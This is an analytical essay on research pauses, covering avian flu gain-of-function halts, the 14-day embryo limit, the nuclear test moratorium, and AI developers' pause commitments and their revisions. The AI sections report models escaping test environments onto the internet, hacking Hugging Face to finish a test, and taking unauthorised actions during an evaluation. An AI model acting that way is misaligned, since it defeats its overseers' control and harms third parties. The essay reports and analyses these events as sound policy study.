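In October the leaders of the pause argued that it should end (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012, *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*). They described the research as essential for preparing for a pandemic and reported that some countries had met the conditions and others were close. The national reviews they cited disagreed about containment, so the standard researchers could proceed under depended on where they worked. A Dutch commission still considered the enhanced level 3 containment in Rotterdam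 appropriate, while Canada's public health agency required level 4, the highest, for H5N1 viruses that spread efficiently between people.

Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues declared the pause over in January 2013, just over a year after it began, in the letter *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*. No breach is known. American-funded laboratories had to wait a few weeks longer, until the government issued criteria for funding such work. The rival reading is weak here, because the reviews dealt with laboratory precautions and did little to settle how dangerous the viruses would be in people.

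### The American funding pause and the 2025 order

The next halt came from the government in October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories involving anthrax, bird flu and forgotten vials of smallpox. The White House announced that it would fund no new gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS or MERS viruses. This meant work expected to make a virus more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. The White House asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. The pause was to last until the government had assessed the risks and benefits and adopted a policy for future grants.

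Agencies could exempt work that they considered urgently necessary for public health or national security. The pause initially stopped 21 NIH projects, and the NIH later let ten of them continue, five on influenza and five on MERS. The NIH was therefore deciding whether to exempt projects that it had chosen to fund.

Other work continued because the NIH decided the pause did not cover it. In 2016 it let EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that supported coronavirus research in Wuhan, keep making hybrid bat viruses. If a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as its parent virus, EcoHealth was to stop and report it immediately. This trigger was precise, but the NIH depended on the grant holder to report it. The NIH said in 2021 that mice infected with one hybrid had become unexpectedly ill and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the illness in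 its 2018 progress report. The hybrids were too distantly related to the virus behind COVID-19 to have caused the pandemic.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the government added a layer of review (The Verge, *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding*, 2017). A health department committee would examine grants for research likely to create a more dangerous pandemic virus, but only if the funding agency referred them. By 2021 the committee had reviewed three projects.

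In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order that broadened the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy within 120 days. In June the NIH (2025) announced that it would end funding for dangerous gain-of-function projects in countries of concern or without adequate oversight, and suspend others. It halted more than 40 awards that summer, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research by Treatment Action Group's count, and a senior official flagged 172 more. These suspensions began without the new policy, which Reason (2025) noted in September had missed its deadline.

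The definition of restricted research includes making a microbe resistant to treatment, which tuberculosis researchers may do to find out how resistance arises. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it, so some of the NIH's suspensions look like false triggers. The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) reports that the NIH also stopped some antibody studies that had no direct connection to a pathogen.

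The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a microbe more transmissible, helping it to evade immunity and recreating an extinct one. An independent body reviews projects that might fall within the ban, but it only recommends a decision to the funding agency.

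The policy also improves on the 2017 arrangement, under which the funding agency decided what to refer for review. Researchers must now declare in writing whether their work might be covered, and each year the review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that say it isn't. If audits were the only way to catch a false declaration, the penalty would have to be at least four times the gain from cheating to deter it. A researcher who fails to recognise and report banned work can lose federal life science funding for up to five years, which many university laboratories would not survive.

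The ban's wording is less satisfactory. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter rules, told journalists in a report carried by Huxiu that the policy could prove too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to frighten people away from infectious disease research altogether. The American Society for Microbiology, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, would rather pay for safer facilities and training than risk banning work that helps detect and treat disease. A vague trigger can deter harmless work and still let determined researchers argue that theirs is allowed.

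The halted projects cannot resume until the review body exists and agencies have issued their own guidance. The NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives agencies 120 days to issue the guidance, or until mid-November 2026, but the policy itself allows 180 days, or until January 2027. In 2012 the flu researchers' pause would have ended if they had not agreed to extend it. The current halt continues if officials do nothing, so their delays hold up researchers, including those whose projects were never dangerous.

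### The 14-day limit on human embryos

In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed a 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory. Parliament put the limit into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, and many other countries adopted it. Research must stop at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever is sooner. The streak is a line of cells that marks the start of the body plan, and once it has formed, the embryo can normally no longer split into twins. Breaking the limit carries up to ten years in prison.

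Warnock wanted a limit that regulators could check. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her explanation that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records". She did not claim that an embryo's moral status changes overnight.

For its first quarter of a century, the 14-day rule barely restricted scientists, because they could not keep embryos alive for nearly that long. BioEdge's *UK scientists to push for 28-day limit on cultivation of embryos* gives this as the main reason nobody questioned the rule. In 2016, teams at Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York grew embryos for 12 to 13 days and ended the experiments to stay within the limit. Calls to extend it began the same year.

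Until 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research listed growing human embryos past 14 days among the experiments its members should not do. That year it removed the entry and recommended public engagement before any change in national rules, as Bristows' *Human embryo research* describes. In 2024 Britain's regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, recommended extending the limit to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. The authority's chief executive justified the proposal by saying that researchers can increasingly sustain embryos beyond 14 days and could learn from doing so.

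That reasoning closely fits the hypothesis. No study has shown that a 20-day embryo matters less than people thought in 1984, and the rule was never based on an estimate of physical danger. Scientists can now do the work, however, and they expect to learn from it, perhaps about miscarriage and congenital disorders. Neither fact is relevant to people who believe the embryo's moral status changes at about the time the limit is set. The Bishop of Chelmsford argued in the House of Lords that the limit should stay because individuation and identity matter to moral status (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Chelmsford speaks in debate on fertility treatments*, 2026).

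Even so, the limit has survived a decade of pressure. The regulator can recommend a change, but only Parliament can make one. In the June 2026 debate, a minister said there was no time for it in the current session (Hansard, 2026). Baroness Deech, a former chair of the regulator, suggested letting ministers extend the limit by secondary legislation, which would make later changes much easier. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, planned to publish a review of the rule in autumn 2026, and its *Public dialogue* page still described the matter as open on 3 December.

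No laboratory in Britain is known to have broken the 14-day rule. Scientists in Israel and Britain even stopped growing embryo-like structures made from stem cells at about 14 days, although it was unclear whether the limit applied to them, BBC Science Focus reports. Limits can also be too broad. According to the Nuffield Council, Australia's decision to treat such structures as embryos has effectively halted research on them there.

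### Why researchers complied

| | Recombinant DNA | H5N1 | US funding pause | 14-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could laboratories already do the work? | Yes | Yes, and two had | Yes | Not until about 2016 |
| Who could end the halt? | Scientists, at a planned meeting | The researchers who had paused | The government | Parliament |
| What if nobody acted? | The halt continued | The work resumed after 60 days | The halt continued | The limit stays |
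| How long did it last? | 7 months | 12 months | 3 years 2 months | 36 years so far |

The hypothesis explains the pressure on these limits but not the compliance with them. In three of the four cases, laboratories could do the work from the start and researchers objected almost at once, yet they largely complied. The 14-day limit has also held since scientists came close to it in 2016. For the 25 years before that, it faced little pressure because scientists could not reach it, and in that time other countries copied it and British scientists built their work around it. Since 2016, the law has done more to preserve it. These four cases are famous because a halt took place, so they cannot show how often scientists considered a halt and carried on.

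Better knowledge of the risks explains only one of the relaxations well, the loosening of the recombinant DNA guidelines. In the two virus cases, work resumed once governments had approved precautions or a review procedure. That may have been reasonable, since a hazard matters less if it cannot escape, but the quality of the decision then depended on that of the review. The 2025 order tightened the rules again mainly because of political concern after COVID-19, whose origin remains disputed.

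Compliance was easier because the people involved were few and depended on one another. In 1974 only a few laboratories had the skills and materials to join DNA, and Cohen asked those who requested his plasmid to promise not to use it for the experiments that worried him. One NIH institute had funded both H5N1 studies, and the researchers wanted to publish in journals already under pressure from the government. A scientist who ignored either pause would have risked grants, publications and the goodwill of colleagues who would review their later proposals and papers. Unlike the nuclear test moratorium of 1958, none of these halts had to hold between hostile powers.

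The commercial stakes were also small at first. No company was about to sell a ferret-transmissible flu virus or depended on research with 15-day embryos. The insulin race suggests how quickly that can change. American rules still leave a gap for privately funded work. The 2026 policy can only encourage institutions without federal money to follow it, and its drafters acknowledge that a complete ban would need new legislation. A frontier AI developer is more like those institutions than like Berg's colleagues. It funds its research with money from investors and customers, has rivals who would take advantage of a pause, and does not need a journal's approval to release a model.

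## AI developers' own promises to pause

Frontier developers have usually promised to pause through if-then commitments, under which they will apply stated safeguards or pause if a model reaches a stated capability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published such a policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar ones. Unlike Berg and his colleagues, who halted work they could already do, the AI companies wrote their limits for models that did not yet exist. By 2026 they were building those models.

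### From capability test to pause

Under an if-then commitment, a developer tests a model for a dangerous capability and compares the result with a threshold it set in advance. If the model has reached the threshold and the required safeguards aren't in place, the developer pauses until they are. The developer doesn't have to stop work over a danger that may never appear, and people who disagree about when the danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does.

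Every step in Anthropic's commitment on chemical and biological weapons took place except the pause. The threshold was a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use these weapons. The required safeguards, which Anthropic called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), included better protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model) and programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time.

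Testing turned out to be the hardest step. From October 2024, Anthropic's staff had to make a positive case that a model was well short of the threshold, so an unclear result counted against the model. Later models passed most of the quick biology tests, which meant staff could no longer argue that the risk was low, but did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models. The safeguards were ready, so these events did not show whether Anthropic would have paused without them.

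Anthropic had meanwhile been changing the rules. In its online change log, Anthropic (2026) discloses that it completed one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The next version of the rules allowed six months, on the grounds that tight deadlines led to worse tests. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed what the security standard had to withstand, so that it excluded all sophisticated insiders rather than only highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model and that few employees were capable of stealing one. That argument may be correct, but when a company amends a requirement just before it takes effect, outsiders can't tell whether the change corrects a mistake or saves the company from a delay.

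### The 2026 revision

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. Its change log describes the earlier promise as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The new version recommends safeguards for the whole industry but states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Some promises to delay development remain, but they depend on what competitors do.

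Anthropic replaced the promise with three things. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". Every three to six months it issues a risk report explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers. An outside reviewer must comment on a report if it covers a model that could double the pace of AI progress and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The reviewer can publish criticism but cannot stop the company from going ahead. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, normally make that decision.

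Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May, but none of the revisions restored the promise to pause. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, as any company is. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

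Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change in the post announcing version 3.0. The thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments that a danger had arrived. Governments had acted slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. Some safeguards that more capable models would need were probably beyond any single company. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". The new policy adds that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

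The argument from ambiguity is the weakest of these, because when Anthropic faced an ambiguous result in 2025, it applied the safeguards anyway. Ambiguity explains why the thresholds failed to convince outsiders, but it gives Anthropic little reason to drop the consequence of crossing them.

The argument about competitors is stronger, since a halt that gives the lead to a careless rival could leave everyone worse off. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too. By its own account, it already expected some later safeguards to be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and it hoped that governments would be helping by then. It made the promise partly in the expectation of that help, and withdrew the promise when the help looked unlikely to come. Anthropic argued that halting alone would do less good, not that the danger was smaller than it had feared. Its change of mind therefore falls somewhere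 between that of Verbeek's boy, who has learned something, and that of Ulysses, who has only come closer to the Sirens.

The timing supports the less generous comparison. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic had decided that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross its next threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that this conclusion was becoming hard to reach with confidence and was more subjective than it would like. British scientists also began asking for a longer limit on embryo research when they came close to the existing one, but they needed Parliament to change it, whereas Anthropic needed only the approval of its own board, which had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

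Anthropic considered keeping the promise in name by defining the later safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Because it withdrew the promise openly, outsiders at least know they can no longer rely on it.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the revision, argues instead that such policies can be useful without being "ironclad". If many developers adopt a safeguard voluntarily, governments will find it easier to require it later. Anthropic offers some evidence for this by pointing to laws in California and New York that now require developers to publish safety frameworks. The ASL-3 commitment also gave Anthropic's staff a reason to build better screening programs before they needed them. But a policy can do all this without binding anyone. Critics of the revision similarly argue that the old policy never bound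 Anthropic, because Anthropic could amend it.

Because the policy was voluntary, the penalty F in the condition pF > B was mainly damage to Anthropic's reputation, which was not enough to make the company keep its promise. Reputational damage also affects developers unevenly, because a company that never promised to pause cannot be accused of breaking its word.

### Halt clauses elsewhere

Anthropic had made a similar promise jointly with its competitors in May 2024, when it and 15 other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Each company set its own thresholds, and nobody could enforce them. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's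 policy is hard to reconcile with this commitment, which made no exception for a developer whose rivals carry on.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, December 2025), a study by outside researchers, gave 12 published company frameworks low scores overall, even though Anthropic had not yet withdrawn its promise to pause.

Some developers' frameworks explicitly called for a halt. Meta's framework of February 2025 called for the company to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, treated a pause in development as one of several possible responses.

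OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model that reaches the High threshold needs strong safeguards before release. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. An internal group advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, the company's leadership accepts or rejects its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

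The word "specified" makes the halt easier to end, because a company can specify a safeguard well before building it. But elsewhere the framework sets a higher standard, requiring safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

One of the triggers for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework is precise but would come late. AI would have to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for instance in four weeks, and keep up that pace for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI could build three more generations before the trigger was met. The framework also has an earlier trigger, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but OpenAI would have more room to argue about whether it had one.

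### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

Events soon tested OpenAI's halt clause. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was evaluating, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased one, escaped from the test environment onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently looking for material that would help them complete the test (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). A few weeks later, OpenAI found that Astra, another forthcoming model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model meets this threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without human help.

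OpenAI described its response in three posts. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed the finding about Astra and a partial pause in work on it. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) revealed a wider slowdown. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and reported that the largest training run had restarted. Much of the halted work was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

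| Work at OpenAI | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters with tools that could execute code or reach the internet | Stopped straight after the July incident, then resumed task by task under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Stopped for two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold until 28 August |
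| Work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements | Paused from 7 August until it met them |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September |
| Other small-scale training and evaluations, other research, and customer products | Continued |

The July breakout did not in itself require any of this. The framework's triggers are based on a model's capabilities, and OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High for cyberattacks, a level that requires safeguards but not a halt. The two-week stop in training therefore appears to have been a voluntary response to the incident.

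Astra is a harder case. If a model reaches the Critical level, the April 2025 wording requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified suitable safeguards. On 7 August OpenAI said only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, so it could argue that the halt had not been triggered. It also announced stricter controls that day and paused work that did not meet them, so it could argue that it had specified the safeguards in time. But on 18 August OpenAI reported that it had spent the intervening weeks defining the security requirements and had only started to implement them, while some training of Astra continued. None of the three posts mentions the instruction to halt further development.

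The framework probably influenced OpenAI, since the company cited it on 7 August as the reason for the new controls. But OpenAI itself decided whether the trigger had been met, which work to stop and when the safeguards were good enough. Within 25 days of saying it couldn't rule out the Critical level, it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It also announced that it would revise the framework. The revision may well make the rules stricter, but in changing them just after a trigger was met, OpenAI would be using the same power that Anthropic used in February.

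Outsiders learned about the two-week pause only afterward and could not check the reason for it. Liu (2026), writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported suspicions that developers might start using safety to explain training runs that were going badly. No evidence suggests that OpenAI did this, and the slowdown cost it money. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who estimated that the computing used to investigate the break-in alone cost between $4 million and $15 million.

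The slowdown also led to a small if-then commitment with a better default. If the new monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Doubt therefore leads to a halt, whereas doubt about Astra's capabilities led to negotiation over what had to stop. A false alarm also causes little disruption, because it interrupts one task rather than a company's whole research programme.

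OpenAI's first round of improvements did not prevent another escape. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the company paused training again in late September, after its agents had escaped from a secure test environment the previous weekend. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in August that the company would "act unilaterally" until the industry agreed on common standards. The two pauses in two months support his statement, though each came only after an escape.

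Anthropic also paused that summer. It stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). By then Anthropic had no unconditional promise to pause, while OpenAI still had its halt clause, yet the two companies acted similarly. This suggests that the incidents mattered more than the promises. Pressure from employees may also have mattered more, since over 1,100 people at four leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary.

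Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit working on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Even a sincere company cannot offer that if it pauses only after its models have broken into someone else's systems.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic took its next steps before any new incident. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer and that work on reducing its risks needed time to catch up. On 30 November, he announced two measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

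The first was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining the company's next model. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic delayed it to improve its security and the alignment of its models, meaning how reliably they behave as intended. It also moved more than 100 technical employees off work on making models more capable, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

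The delay puts a company in a race at a disadvantage, but it is a decision rather than a commitment. By January it will be a sunk cost in Patell and Guest's sense and will give Anthropic no further reason to wait. It may also reveal little about the company's motives, because outsiders do not know whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November.

The second measure is closer to a commitment device. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes Amodei as saying that even a short wait prevents the tightest version of this loop and gives human researchers more time to study a model before it contributes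 to the next one.

Amodei wants a law to impose a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend. He called Anthropic's shorter wait an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the shorter wait so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He argued that if six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, six waits of 14 days would gain 84 days. He considered this estimate generous because it assumes no progress during the waits.

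That assumption matters a great deal. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the waits into a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In their results, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The total delay is only two to three times the length of the wait because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September about the benefits of gaining "even an extra year or two". By this estimate, a 60-day wait, the lower end of the range he wants in law, would gain about a third of a year. The figures depend on assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up research, which nobody can yet check, but the reason for the small effect does not depend on the exact numbers.

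An advantage of a fixed wait is that it matters more as progress accelerates. A 14-day wait takes up about 8% of the cycle if a new generation takes 180 days, and half of it if a generation takes 28 days. If each generation had to be built with the one before it, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 60-day wait would allow six, even if training took no time. Neither limit is strict in practice, because an older model can do much of the work of building the next one.

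The fixed number of days also makes the rule clearer than Anthropic's old thresholds. As with Warnock's limit for embryos, anyone can count the days, and a company that has promised to wait 14 days cannot cut the wait short by claiming that the science is ambiguous. The start of the count is less clear, because Anthropic decides when training has finished and whether a model advances the frontier. It can also end the experiment when it likes. Outsiders would also need to know what its researchers were doing with the model, which they could learn only from Anthropic or the evaluators it has let inside.

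Häggström's deeper objection is that a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop, even if its rivals do not. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, also wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, mainly to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a joint slowdown. If negotiations failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that it would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that the technology has great benefits and can be built safely.

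He added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is still a promise to halt, and it does not depend on competitors. But its trigger is a change of mind among the people who would have to give up the work, and they have not said what evidence would persuade them.

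## Promises to stop if rivals stop

Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause partly because its rivals might continue development. A developer with that worry can still promise to stop if the others stop too. The effect of such a promise depends on what a developer would gain by continuing after the others stopped.

### When trust is enough

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to stop. The first number in each cell is what A gets, and the second is what B gets.

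| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A continues** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both developers do best if both stop, but one that stops alone gets nothing. Let q be the probability A assigns to B stopping. Stopping gives A an average of 4q, and continuing gives it 3q + 2(1 − q) = q + 2. Stopping is better for A only if 4q > q + 2, which requires q to be above two thirds. The same holds for B. So even if both developers prefer a joint halt to any other outcome, they will both continue if each thinks the other is only 60% likely to stop.

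A conditional promise can solve this problem. If A promises to do whatever B does, and B believes it, B must choose between a joint halt worth 4 and a continued race worth 2. The promise is believable without a penalty, because once B has stopped, A gets 4 by stopping and only 3 by continuing. But if both developers promise to stop as soon as the other does, both can continue forever without breaking their promises, so one of them has to stop first or they have to agree on a date.

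A joint halt is also harder to reach with more developers. If a halt works only when everyone joins, and a developer thinks each of its four rivals is independently 90% likely to stop, the chance that all four stop is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, just under the threshold. Employees who pledge to act only if enough colleagues do the same face a similar calculation.

If the lone continuer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because a clear lead would let it dominate the market, continuing is worth 5q + 2(1 − q), or 3q + 2. This exceeds 4q, the value of stopping, for every possible q. Trust no longer helps, because even a developer that is certain its rival will stop does better by continuing. If a developer that continues after its rival has stopped expects to lose x, the pF of the earlier condition, stopping is better when q > 2/(1 + x). An expected loss of 1 is too small, a loss of 2 restores the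 two-thirds threshold, and a loss of 3 lowers it to one half.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, studied such penalties in a model of a race between two teams. A team that skips safety precautions saves money and works s times as fast, but risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings. If the chance of disaster is below 1 − 1/s, the teams are better off taking the risk. If it is above 1 − 1/(3s), they take precautions without prompting. In between, they would be better off if both were careful, but they tend to race. If skipping precautions makes teams 1.5 times as fast, this middle range runs from 33% to 78%.

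In the model, teams can then sign a pledge to take precautions, which takes effect only if both sign. The other team or an outside institution can slow down a signatory that cheats, but a team that refuses to sign goes unpunished. In the middle range of risk, the pledge usually produced more safety than punishing every risky team, signatory or not. Teams willing to sign also race if the other team refuses, so refusing brings no advantage. At low risk, the pledge left teams free to take worthwhile risks that blanket punishment would have discouraged. But when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher just as much, some teams signed and then cheated.

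Two of the model's assumptions make the pledge look better than it would be in practice. The first is that a disaster harms only the team that took the risk, so leaving teams that refuse the pledge unpunished does no harm to bystanders. The second is that teams can see each other cheating and respond before the race is over.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain once stopped testing nuclear weapons based on parallel promises, without a treaty. The Soviet Union went first, in March 1958, but reserved the right to resume if the others kept testing. It had just finished a large series of tests, whereas the United States was about to begin one and went ahead with it. In August President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban would open in Geneva, provided the Soviet Union did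 not test either. Britain made a similar offer.

The common date meant that no country had to stop first, but it also gave the laboratories a deadline to beat. The Americans and Soviets rushed through dozens of tests that autumn, and the Soviet Union carried out two more in early November, after the talks had begun. Eisenhower declared that the November tests freed the United States from its promise, but that it would hold off testing for the time being. If he had strictly matched Soviet conduct, the moratorium would have ended in its first week. Instead, none of the three countries tested again for almost 34 months, except for some very small American experiments.

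Both sides loosened their promises. Washington extended its suspension of nuclear tests to the end of 1959, and then Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume, though it would give notice first. The Soviet government had said in August 1959 that it would not test unless the Western powers did. France, an American ally that had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and three more by April 1961, which allowed Moscow to argue that its condition no longer held. The United States also reinterpreted its promise to permit experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy, which it classed as safety experiments rather than weapons tests. Los Alamos secretly carried them out from January 1960.

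Meanwhile the negotiators in Geneva failed to agree on inspections, which were needed because small underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes. In July 1961, while the talks continued and a crisis built over Berlin, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that testing would resume. The Soviet government announced the decision on 30 August and tested on 1 September. It set off more than 50 explosions in about two months, including the largest in history. The United States tested underground two weeks after the first Soviet explosion, but it was not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962. In March 1962, President John F. Kennedy said the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

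The promises held for nearly three years between hostile powers. They failed when one side came to value new tests more, as if the payoff for continuing alone had risen from 3 to 5, and nobody had arranged a penalty for that case. The Soviet Union also gained by preparing for new tests during the moratorium. An AI developer could do the same during a joint pause by buying chips and designing its next training run, and an inspector who checked only whether training had stopped would not notice.

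### The clauses AI companies have written

One of the oldest promises to halt AI development applies when a rival is ahead. OpenAI's 2018 Charter says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. This is sensible because a leader with nobody close behind can slow down without being overtaken. But OpenAI decides whether a rival's values are good enough, and the Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

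It is unclear whether OpenAI's promise still stands. The Charter was still on the company's website in June 2026, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published two months earlier, sets out the company's current principles without repeating the clause, as Euronews (2026) pointed out. The nearest equivalent is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Anthropic, by contrast, announced that it had dropped its old promise.

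When Anthropic dropped that promise, it added an appendix of narrower commitments that depend on what its competitors do. They concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined in version 3.0 of its policy as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
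| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These commitments do not require Anthropic to delay in what may be the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risks its competitors already impose, it must publish an analysis of them, and if that argument plays a major role, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. The company also admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Both promises to delay require clear or strong evidence about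 competitors, so Anthropic may continue development when in doubt.

Anthropic has since narrowed the trigger. Version 3.4, from July 2026, specifies that a model does not count as highly capable if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI's help. Anthropic reasoned that whatever was holding progress back might continue to do so. That may be right, but the change also means that AI could be doing much of the research before either promise to delay applied.

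Anthropic made a broader offer in June 2026, in an essay about AI systems that build their own successors. According to Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*, the company wrote that if developers could verify that others around the world had stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", as long as others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. In the essay, Anthropic recognised that a credible pause must specify what would trigger it, who would judge it and what would end it, but did not propose any of these.

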